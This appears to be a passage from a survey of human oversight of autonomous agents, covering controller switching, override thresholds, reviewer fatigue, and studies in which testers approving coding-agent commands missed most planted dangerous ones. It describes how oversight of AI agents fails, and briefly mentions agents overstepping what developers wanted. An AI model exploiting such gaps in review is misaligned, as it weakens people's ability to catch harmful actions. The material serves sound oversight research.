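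Every step has two layers. In the first, the switching policy picks a controller d, who takes action a with probability p_d(a | s). In the second, the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). If all these probabilities are known, the lowest expected cost from step t onwards is

v_t(s, d_prev) = min over d of { c_c(d) + c_x(d, d_prev) + Σₐ p_d(a | s) · [ c_e(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d) ] }

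No cost remains after the last step, so a program can start there and work backwards. The controller chosen at step t appears again in v_{t+1}, so the rule accounts for later switching costs.

If the probabilities are unknown, the algorithm, UCRL2-MC, has to estimate them. It repeats four steps:

1. Count how often each controller has chosen each action in each state, and how often each action has led to each next state.
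2. Build a *confidence set* around each estimated distribution, which is a range of distributions that are still plausible. The sets for the controllers are separate from those for the environment. Four times as many observations make a set about half as wide.
3. Solve the recursion using the most favourable probabilities in each set.
4. Run the resulting switching policy for one episode and add the new observations to the counts.

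The third step makes the algorithm optimistic about situations it has rarely seen. If a person has hardly ever driven in heavy traffic, the confidence set there is wide, and its most favourable member describes a good driver. The algorithm therefore tends to give that person control, and its estimate becomes more realistic with more observations. This is an efficient way to learn in simulation, but in a real car it would mean letting bad drivers drive in heavy traffic to find out that they are bad at it.

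### What separate estimates gain

Balazadeh and colleagues compare the regret of their algorithm with that of UCRL2, a generic method that treats the choice of a controller as an ordinary action and learns only which state tends to follow each choice. In the table, S, A and D are the numbers of states, actions and controllers, N is the number of teams, and T is the number of steps per team. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors and assume there are fewer controllers than states.

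| Algorithm | Regret bound, one team | Regret bound, N teams in similar environments |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | L · S · √(D · T) | N · L · S · √(D · T) |
| UCRL2-MC | L · S · √(A · T) | L · S · √(A · N · T) + N · L · √(A · S · D · T) |

Both bounds grow with the square root of T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. With a single team, the new algorithm's bound is worse than UCRL2's whenever there are more actions than controllers, because the new algorithm has to learn the effect of each action in each state, while UCRL2 only has to learn the effect of choosing each controller. With three actions and two controllers, the new algorithm's bound is √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 times as large.

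The separate estimates become useful when a manufacturer has many cars. Turning left at a given spot has the same effect whoever is at the wheel, so all teams can share their data about the environment and only have to learn about their own drivers. UCRL2 mixes the two kinds of information, so what it learns about one driver is of little use for another. For N teams, the ratio of the new bound to the old one is

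√( A / (D · N) ) + √( A / S )

With ten teams, three actions, two drivers per team and 1,875 states, this is 0.39 + 0.04 = 0.43. These are upper limits on regret, though, and an algorithm with a smaller limit does not always have less regret in practice.

Those numbers of states and actions come from a driving simulation with three lanes. Each cell of the road is clear (cost 0) or contains grass (2), a stone (4) or a car (10). The vehicle advances one row per step for ten steps, and the driver can go left, right or straight on. The machine driver had trained on roads without cars. The simulated human looked at the three cells ahead, estimated the cost of each with a random error, and chose the cell with the lowest estimate. These errors often made the human mistake grass for open road but rarely overlook a car, so the human drove better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse on empty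 roads.

The algorithm learned to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the human in heavy traffic. When the researchers removed the penalties of 0.2 per step of human control and 0.1 per switch, it used the human more often. Over 20,000 episodes with one team, it had about as much regret as UCRL2, even though its regret bound is worse. With ten teams that shared data, it had significantly less regret than UCRL2. On RiverSwim, a standard problem with six states in a row, the algorithm did worse relative to UCRL2 with more actions and better with more controllers, which also fit the theory.

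The driving simulation is a better test of who should drive in which traffic than of when to hand back, because traffic stayed the same throughout nearly nine in ten episodes.

The model also assumes that each controller's behaviour depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Balazadeh and colleagues note that the theory still holds if a driver behaves differently just after a switch, as long as the algorithm keeps separate estimates for that case. This would cover a person who drives badly for one step after taking over, but not one who needs ten steps to recover. The person can take control only when the algorithm assigns it, and the researchers left differences in reaction time to later work.

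### Overrides that can fail

An operator who reaches for the controls does not always get them in time. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, model this as a game in which the operator and the agent each decide at every step whether to act or stay idle. While the agent has control, there are three possibilities:

- If both act, control passes to the operator for certain.
- If only the operator acts, control passes with probability p.
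- If the operator stays idle, the agent keeps control.

While the operator has control, the agent takes over only if both act. The operator incurs a cost *h* for acting and the agent incurs a cost *a*, whether or not control changes hands.

Both players minimise the same total cost, so the game is equivalent to a single decision process with two decision-makers. *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version by Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), also covers the case where the operator's and agent's costs differ somewhat.

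Let V_A be the expected future cost if the agent drives next, and let G be the amount by which this exceeds the cost if the operator drives next. Like the operator's lead in the warehouse, G is positive when the operator would do better. While the agent has control, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | V_A |
| The operator overrides alone | V_A − pG + h |
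| Both agree to a handover | V_A − G + h + a |

An override is at least as good as doing nothing if pG ≥ h, or G ≥ h/p. It is at least as good as an agreed handover if (1 − p)G ≤ a, or G ≤ a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

h/p ≤ a/(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives h(1 − p) ≤ ap, and therefore

p ≥ h/(h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, call this the critical override threshold. Below it, an override fails so often that the operator should either obtain the agent's cooperation, at the extra cost a, or leave it in control. If the operator and the agent have equal costs, the critical value is 0.5. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, it is 0.6, and the best choices are:

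| p | Leave the agent in control | Override alone | Agree to a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | G below 0.5 | Never | G above 0.5 |
| 0.7 | G below 0.43 | G from 0.43 to 0.67 | G above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | G below 0.33 | G from 0.33 to 2 | G above 2 |

A handback costs h + a because both have to act, so it is worthwhile only when G is below −(h + a), which is −0.5 here. With p = 0.7, whoever has control should keep it while G is between −0.5 and 0.43. A less reliable override moves only the takeover threshold.

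The top row of the table differs from the theorem in both 2026 papers because the theorem does not compare an agreed handover with doing nothing. With p = 0.4, the theorem recommends a handover whenever G is above a/(1 − p) = 0.33. At G = 0.4, the operator and the agent would therefore give up 0.5 to save 0.4. Leaving out the comparison does not affect the critical value of p, but when p is below that value, the published rule recommends handovers at values of G that are too low to justify them.

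The two papers also interpret p differently. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which may depend on delays in the interface. In the other paper, it is the operator's *override propensity*, or how likely the operator is to intervene at all. The derivation fits the first meaning better because it adds h even when control does not change hands, and an operator who never tries to intervene should not incur h. If h applied only when a takeover happened, the expected cost of an override would be V_A − pG + ph. Overriding would then be better than doing nothing whenever G was above h, whatever the value of p, and there would be no critical threshold.

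### Simulations with linear dynamics

To calculate G, Banik and Hovakimyan restrict the model to *linear-quadratic* systems. The state x measures how far the system is from its target. Both drivers make corrections proportional to the error, so each step multiplies x by a fixed number, or by a fixed matrix if x has several components. All costs, including those of switching, are proportional to the square of the error. If x has a single component, x² appears in every term of the comparison and cancels out, so the rule depends only on the time left and on who has control, and it can be computed in advance.

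This form is convenient, but it makes a takeover cost four times as much when the error doubles, and nothing when the system is exactly on target. It cannot represent a fixed charge such as the warehouse's 0.75, under which the operator would normally leave small errors to the agent and take over for large ones.

The first simulation has one component and lasts 40 steps. Human control reduces the error by 9% per step, compared with 6% for the agent, but costs more. With h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, the critical value of p is 0.35/0.55 ≈ 0.636. Overrides were optimal only when p was about 0.68 or higher, because G must also fall between h/p and a/(1 − p), a range that is very narrow just above the critical value. At p = 0.9, an override was optimal in 32 of the 40 steps.

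In the second simulation, a car has to stay in the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second. The table gives the worst-case cost for a starting error of a given size.

| Who drives | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 270.19 |
| Operator throughout | 222.54 |
| Fixed-interval switching | 230.20 |
| *Flip-Team* rule, agent starts | 219.79 |
| *Flip-Team* rule, operator starts | 219.54 |

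The rule reduces the cost by almost 19% compared with the agent alone, but by little more than 1% compared with the operator alone. Most of the improvement over the agent therefore comes from having the better driver rather than from switching at the right time. The simulation also does not test overrides, because p was 0.6, below the critical value of 0.667 for these costs, and so only agreed handovers were worth making.

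Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a drone that has to descend to a target height in 30 steps. They set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2. They set p to 0.3 at the start of the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end.

| Who flies | Total cost | Switches on average | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Operator throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Operator whenever the error is above 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
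| Optimal switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The switching rule's cost was 6% lower than the operator's alone and 11% lower than the agent's alone. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match these costs. The rule with a single error threshold did worse than either driver alone. The researchers attribute this to unnecessary switches, but this rule switched only about half as often as the best rule, so the timing of the switches must have mattered more than their number.

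The drone result also conflicts with the theorem. According to the paper, the best policy has the operator try to override from the start whenever the agent is in control. But p was 0.3 for the first nine steps, half the critical value, and the theorem rules out overrides there. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the rule, even apart from its use of a simulated operator with known values of p.

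In practice, a designer would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest dividing the number of overrides by the number of steps at which the agent had control and did not request a handover. To follow changes during a run, they update the estimate after each step:

new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1 − λ) · (1 if the operator overrode, 0 otherwise)

With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after an override and falls to 0.45 after a step without one. If the estimate drops below the critical value, they recommend alerting the operator or making it easier to take over. However, an attentive operator will rarely override a reliable agent, so the estimate will fall just as it would for an operator who has stopped paying attention.

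## What the models assume about the operator

Most of the rules so far treat the operator as a fixed policy with known success rates. They assume that the warehouse operator crosses crowded aisles safely 95% of the time, knows both this rate and the robot's, recognises each aisle in time, and drives as well on the hundredth takeover as on the first. When one of these assumptions fails, the best rule can change or even reverse.

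### How good the operator has to be

Let p be the operator's chance of crossing a crowded aisle safely. After its cost of 2, a takeover is worth 30p − 20 − 2, and letting the robot cross is worth 4. The operator should therefore take over only if

30p − 22 > 4, or p > 26/30 ≈ 0.867

The robot succeeds 80% of the time, but an operator who succeeds 85% of the time still lowers the return by taking over. Taking over subtracts 2 from the return, and a safe crossing is worth 30 more than a collision, so the operator's success rate has to be higher than the robot's by 2/30, or about 6.7 percentage points, just to break even. If the robot succeeds more than 93.3% of the time, even a perfect driver would lower the return by taking over. If it succeeds less than two thirds of the time, stopping is better than letting it cross, so the operator has to do better than stopping, which requires a success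 rate p with 30p − 22 > 0, or p > 0.733.

An operator's performance can also vary. Suppose the operator succeeds 95% of the time when alert and 75% when distracted, and is distracted half the time. A takeover gains 2.5 if the operator is alert and loses 3.5 if the operator is distracted. A rule that always calls the operator to crowded aisles then loses 0.5 per aisle on average, although half of the takeovers are worth making.

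Real corrections are often far from expert. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each correction and divided this by the time it would take after the best possible action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations of a whole task. In 83.0% of takeovers, the robot approached its goal more slowly than an expert policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further away. The participants already knew how to control robots remotely, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason.

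### What the operator can see

An operator who drives no better than the robot can still help by seeing something the robot cannot. Suppose half of the crowded aisles contain a spill that the robot's sensors miss. The robot always crosses a dry aisle safely and crosses a wet one safely 60% of the time, so it succeeds 80% of the time overall. A crossing is worth 10 in a dry aisle and −2 in a wet one. If the operator sees the spills on a camera and stops the robot before each wet aisle, the average value of a crowded aisle rises from 4 to 5, even though the operator never drives.

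Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, give a more extreme example, in which a physician makes worse decisions than a coin toss but is still worth consulting. At each visit, the physician measures whether a patient's corticosteroid level is low or high and decides whether to give a drug. The best treatment also depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which the physician knows but the agent does not, because of privacy rules. Averaging over the four equally likely combinations of mood and wealth gives these chances that the patient is healthy after the visit:

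| Corticosteroid level | Either treatment, without the physician's opinion | The physician's choice | The opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

An agent that sees only the corticosteroid level cannot tell the two treatments apart by their immediate effect, even if it knows every probability in the model. The physician has the missing information but always uses it wrongly, so an agent that asks what the physician intends to do and then does the opposite always chooses correctly.

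Zhang and Bareinboim call this a *counterfactual agent*. An ordinary agent chooses an action x from the state s. A counterfactual agent chooses x from s and the human's intended action x′, by estimating

E[ reward if the agent does x | s, the human intends x′ ]

The best counterfactual agent is never worse than the best ordinary agent, because it can always ignore x′. They perform equally well if the human's decision depends only on things the agent can also observe. If the hidden factors affect only the current decision, the reward and the next state, a program can add x′ to the state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. If the hidden factors persist from one visit to the next, the agent also has to keep a running estimate of them.

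In simulations, the physician earned a total reward of 4,649, random choices earned 12,147, and the best ordinary agent earned 12,162. The counterfactual agent earned 19,650.

This result applies when the physician only gives advice. If the physician could overrule the agent, every override would replace a choice that works about half the time with one that usually fails. The agent also has to know how the physician errs. If the physician improved, or began to state the opposite of the intended treatment to get around the agent, the same rule would choose the worse treatment every time.

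Consulting a person takes time, so Zhang and Bareinboim also study a *hybrid* agent that may consult the human at most a fraction δ of the time. The agent must decide whether to ask before it hears the answer, so this decision can depend on s but not on x′. The total reward was 13,023 with δ at 10%, 15,580 at 50% and 18,736 at 90%.

Half of the advice therefore brought a little less than half of the possible gain. This is probably because, as the table shows, advice raises the chance of good health by 0.30 at both corticosteroid levels, so the agent cannot save its questions for visits where they matter more. In the warehouse, a takeover is worth much more in some aisles than in others, so the first few interventions would bring most of the benefit.

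### What the operator expects the agent to do

An operator who cannot see the agent's next action has to predict it. The formula that Korkmaz and Bıyık use for the probability of an intervention includes this prediction. In full, it averages over the actions that the operator might take:

P(intervene | s) = Σₐ πₕ(a | s) · Φ( Q(s, a) − E[ Q(s, a′) ] − c )

The expected action a′ comes from the operator's *mental model* of the robot, which may differ from the robot's real policy. As before, c is the effort of intervening and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the crowded aisle, with c = 2 and an operator whose own crossing is worth 8.5, the formula gives:

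| Robot's success rate, as the operator believes it to be | Expected value of the robot's crossing | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 7 | 31% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 2% |

Overestimating the robot's success rate by ten percentage points prevents more than two thirds of the takeovers, all of which would have been worth making. An operator who instead underestimates the robot, believing that it succeeds only 80% of the time in clear aisles, will almost always take over there, which costs 2 and gains nothing.

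The formula contains Q, which nobody can observe directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the operator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Then

ln πₕ(a | s) − ln πₕ(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so the probabilities with which a person would choose different actions can replace the differences in value. Their method, MILE, uses this to train the robot's policy and an estimate of the operator's mental model together. It learns from the steps where the operator stays out as well as from the interventions.

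MILE reached an 80% success rate on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. It also matched or beat five other methods on all four simulated tasks. But the simulated operator in those tasks followed the same intervention formula that MILE assumes, so the comparison does not test whether people follow that formula.

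A study with ten people is a better test of the formula. The participants intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and the formula predicted when they would intervene more accurately than a neural network trained on their earlier interventions. It was also more accurate than always predicting that nobody would intervene, which would be right at least 60% of the time. Each participant had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, so they probably had a fairly accurate idea of what it would do. The study does not show how well the formula works for people who misjudge the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that the formula uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

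### When people step in

The recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, which cover about 200,000 time steps, contain this kind of waiting, since people tended to step in after progress had stalled. The researchers turned this into a simple model:

P(intervene) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the value of the situation under a well-trained reference policy, k is the number of steps the operator looks back, and δ is the progress the operator expects over those steps. The probabilities α and β come from the rates at which people intervened. The researchers chose one k and one δ for all participants and tasks, and compared the model with two others on held-out data.

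| Assumed reason for intervening | Share of predicted interventions that occurred | Share of actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| None (random, at the human rate) | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model does best on both measures, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicts do not happen. It is much better at describing the conditions under which people tend to step in than at predicting the exact moment. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions they received used similar words, that would explain part of the result.

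Waiting for the agent to stall can be reasonable, because the operator cannot see Q and a lack of progress is evidence that the agent cannot cope. But waiting protects only against slow failures. A robot that drives into a blocked aisle collides in a single step, before the operator can notice a stall. The threshold rule requires the operator to act before that step.

Programmers who supervise coding agents also seem to react mainly to the direction of the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer wanted (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, perhaps just because such commands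 are rarer.

Operators make many of their corrections after the agent has acted. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they corrected its output, rejected it or reported a failure. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical users.

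### How a simulated operator can mislead

Researchers often test intervention methods with simulated operators because studies with people are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether using simulated operators affects the conclusions. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, over 48 training runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with three simulated operators.

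The ranking of the six methods changed with the operator. HG-DAgger, which trains the robot to imitate corrections, looked better when the simulated operator reacted to poor actions, while HIL-SERL, which adds corrections to the data for reinforcement learning, looked better when interventions came at random. With real people, HIL-SERL did not learn the tasks within the available number of steps. Of the three models, only the progress model put all six methods in the same order as the real participants did.

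This is a good result for the progress model, but it covers only two tasks. Methods can also rank in the same order without having the same success rates, and the top-ranked method was the researchers' own. Much of the evidence on when to intervene also relies on simulated humans. Balazadeh and colleagues, Banik and Hovakimyan, and Straitouri and colleagues all tested their switching rules on simulated humans whose mistakes followed patterns the researchers had chosen. Different patterns could have changed which switching rule did best.

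### Reviewers who tire

If a reviewer becomes less careful with each review, sending them more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 10 reviews but only one in five after that. If an automatic filter forwards 10 actions, 9 of them dangerous, the reviewer catches all 9. If the reviewer gets all 40 in random order, on average only a quarter of the dangerous actions fall in the first 10 reviews, and the reviewer catches an average of 10 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 4.

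Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for coding agents. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max{ 0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C) }

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th, and has a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. A program gives each action a risk score and *escalates* it (sends it to the reviewer) if the score reaches a threshold.

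Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. With C = 25, the best threshold escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated.

The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan notes that the result follows from it. The result also requires risk scores that contain some information. If the scores and the order of the actions were both random, dangerous actions would make up the same share of escalated actions at every threshold. Each extra review would add at least a 20% chance of catching any dangerous action it covered, so escalating everything would be best. Fatigue makes extra reviews harmful only when most of them are of safe actions that use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

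### Putting fatigue into the state

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a more detailed curve in a system called FALCON, which decides whether a computer or a human expert should classify each image in a series. The expert first warms up and then tires. If the expert has already handled ρ images, the chance of a correct answer is

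w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / ρ_peak)², up to the peak

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − ρ_mid))), after the peak

Here w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, ρ_peak is the workload at the peak, ρ_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of their examples, a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after 5 images, then falls towards 70%, passing 85% after 37 or 38. If a warehouse operator's driving followed this curve, the success rate would drop below the break-even value of 0.867 after about 35 takeovers, and from then on the robot should cross crowded aisles alone.

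The workload ρ becomes part of the state and rises by 1 whenever the expert handles an image. This changes the threshold rule. Let W(ρ) be the best return to expect from the remaining cases. A system that can call a person should do so when

immediate gain at workload ρ > cost + W(ρ) − W(ρ + 1)

The difference W(ρ) − W(ρ + 1) is how much the extra case reduces the value of the operator's later work. It resembles the value of saving an override when their number is fixed, except that here the overrides get worse instead of running out. The difference can be negative during the warm-up, because an easy case now prepares the operator for a harder one later.

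Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues also set a lower and an upper limit on the expert's workload, each with its own penalty. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than four other methods at every share of human involvement they tested. It also did well with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data.

All the experts in these tests were simulated. A tired expert was equally likely to misjudge an easy image and a hard one, and none recovered during a session. Only the cases that reached the expert caused fatigue. In this model, an operator who watched a robot for hours without touching the controls would not tire, which is unrealistic for the supervision that most intervention models describe.

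Skill can also decline over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to supervise it. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described this as an irony of automation. Most of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from AI systems other than agents, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain.

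If they are right, fatigue within a day is a reason to call the operator less often, while loss of skill is a reason to call the operator often enough to stay in practice, even when the robot could manage alone. FALCON's lower limit on workload could help keep the operator in practice, although its designers use it only to control how much work the expert gets.

### How carefully people approve actions

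Data from coding agents suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands that a coding agent proposed. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

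Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline supports the idea that reviewers become less careful over time, although testers who worked through more requests may also have differed in other ways. Even the early rate is lower than the 20% that Turan assumes for a completely exhausted reviewer. Since most testers missed the command even early in a session, shorter sessions alone would not have prevented most of the misses.

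An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the total to 89.6%. An operator's value therefore depends on the other safeguards in place. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own files, which may have made them less careful than real users.

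The lower the detection rate, the more time a reviewer spends for each dangerous command caught. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes five seconds. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands needs about 7,400 approvals, or ten hours, to catch one. A reviewer who catches 5% needs 20,000 approvals, or almost 28 hours.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same post. This figure alone is weak evidence of how careful they are, because if 3% of the requests are bad, a perfect reviewer and someone who rejects 3% at random both approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits, which is more informative. People may find it easier to judge a plan than a single command, or may care more about the direction of the work, as the reasons in the developer survey also suggest.

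Many users stop reviewing individual actions. About 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Blockchain News reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. In a model that measures oversight only by the number of approvals, this would count as less supervision.

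Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said that they often do this for at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

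These reports come from the developers themselves and do not show how many dangerous actions people missed. Even so, they make it risky to use an operator's skill at reviewing code to estimate how reliably the same person approves actions.

### Reviewers who disagree

A single success rate for the operator also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. Suppose a warehouse supervisor can only approve or block the robot's crossing of a crowded aisle. If a collision costs L, the crossing is worth

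0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L = 8 − 0.2L

Two competent supervisors can agree on every probability and still make opposite decisions if one assigns a collision a penalty of 20 and the other assigns it 60. The first should approve the action, and the second should block it.

Turan tried to measure this kind of disagreement by giving a language model three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. Each persona classified the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or ones the system should block. The pragmatic persona classified 87 as safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

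Turan told the personas to have different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable, and the figure does not estimate how much real reviewers disagree. The disagreement still matters for the fatigue simulation, because one person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. The personas' majority vote matched that person's labels only 74% of the time, so a different set of labels could give a different best threshold.

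Real developers differ in how much freedom they give their agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate this freedom for 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and the kind of work explained 2.1%. A gate that fits the average developer may therefore interrupt some far too often and others too rarely, even when they use the same agent for the same task.

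## What the models assume about the agent

An intervention rule also requires an estimate of the agent's *reliability*, the probability that it acts acceptably in a given state. Most of the rules so far treat reliability as fixed and known, like the warehouse robot's 80% in crowded aisles. The operator needs more information to use models with weaker assumptions.

| Assumption about reliability | What the operator needs |
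|---|---|
| Fixed and known | The number itself |
| Fixed but unknown | A record of the agent's successes and failures |
| Lower in unfamiliar states | A measure of how familiar each state is |
| Lower just after an error | A record of when errors happened |

### Learning how reliable a robot is

Suppose the warehouse buys a new robot, and nobody knows how well it handles crowded aisles. The operator still succeeds 95% of the time, so a takeover is worth 6.5 after its cost of 2. If the robot's reliability is p, letting it cross is worth 30p − 20. The operator should therefore take over if

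30p − 20 < 6.5, or p < 0.883

A *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe a belief about an unknown probability. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. For a single crossing, only the mean matters, because the value of the crossing rises linearly with p.

Suppose the operator starts with Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.90, and lets the robot drive. The robot fails its first crossing, so the belief becomes Beta(18, 3), the mean drops to 0.857, and the operator takes over. From then on, the operator drives through every crowded aisle and gets no new evidence about the robot's driving. The belief stays at Beta(18, 3), so the operator never hands back control, however good the robot is.

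The failure could easily have been bad luck. Under the updated belief, there is still a 42% chance that the robot's true reliability is above 0.883. A robot exactly as good as the operator has a 23% chance of failing at least once in its first five crossings, and any failure that early makes the takeover permanent. The warehouse then loses 2 at every crowded aisle, because each takeover has a cost and no benefit.

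An operator who distrusts a good robot stops it from driving, and so doesn't get the evidence that would correct the estimate. Overestimating a robot doesn't cause this problem, because the operator lets it drive, sees it fail and corrects the estimate. Data are *censored* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in them. Logs from such a warehouse would also make the excluded robots look worse than they are, because each one's record ends with a failure.

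One solution is to sometimes let the robot act even when a takeover looks better. After the first failure, each test crossing has an expected value of 5.71 instead of 6.5, a loss of 0.79. A single successful test would raise the mean only to 19/22 = 0.864, and the operator would still take over. An operator who plans only one crossing ahead therefore never tests the robot.

A trial of 20 crossings costs 15.7 on average. The operator should trust the robot afterwards if it fails at most once, which has a 30% chance. Averaged over both outcomes, the trial gains 0.26 for every later crowded aisle, so its benefit outweighs its cost if at least 61 of them follow. The right amount of experimentation therefore depends on how long the robot will be in use. It also depends on how bad a failure is. If a collision could injure someone, the warehouse should run the trial in simulation or in an empty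 aisle.

The switching algorithm of Balazadeh and colleagues automatically tries out drivers it has rarely observed, because it assumes they are good. Another option is to collect evidence during the takeover by recording what the robot would have done.

### Novelty and risk

Reliability usually varies from state to state, and it tends to be low in states that differ from the agent's training data. In *ThriftyDAgger*, a method from 2021 that newer ones still use for comparison, Hoque and colleagues estimate two quantities:

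Novelty(s) = how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do in state s

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

Each copy of the robot's policy trains on a different random sample of human demonstrations. Novelty is the variance of the actions the copies propose, which tends to be low in familiar states. Risk is higher when Q_goal, a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, is lower. A human takes over if either novelty or risk passes its threshold.

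The method needs to measure both risk and novelty. A robot may have seen many examples of bringing a spoon to someone's mouth and still be likely to fail, because the movement leaves little room for error. The risk estimate covers such cases, but it is unreliable in states unlike those in its training data, so novelty has to trigger the takeover there.

The user sets the thresholds by choosing the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. With a share of 5%, each threshold is set so that 95% of the states visited so far fall below it. The two signals can exceed their thresholds in different states, so the robot may request help in up to 10% of states. Because the thresholds are relative, even a robot that can handle every state may still request help in the riskiest 5%.

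As in *LazyDAgger*, the human hands back control when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's own, but the estimated risk must also be below its median. This comparison of actions provides evidence about the robot even during a takeover, which makes the censoring problem less severe. However, it shows only whether the robot would have acted like the human at that moment, not whether it would have finished the task.

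The method depends on the accuracy of both estimates, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator in which disagreement between copies was a poor guide to when help was needed. In one, the car in front turned suddenly and the human supervisor saw a need to intervene, but disagreement stayed below the threshold. In the other, the gate requested help on a curve that the supervisor thought the agent could handle. Two examples do not show how common such errors are, but the first is a reminder that copies of a policy can all make the same mistake.

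Cai and colleagues instead train a score to predict when a human would intervene. The target is −1 for the human's actions and +1 for any agent action that differs from the human's by more than a set amount. The method also passes scores back to earlier states, so that the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. As the agent learns to act like the human, the scores fall and it requests help less often. They report a 40% improvement over *ThriftyDAgger* in takeover cost and learning efficiency. Because the score measures disagreement with the human, its quality depends on how well the human drives.

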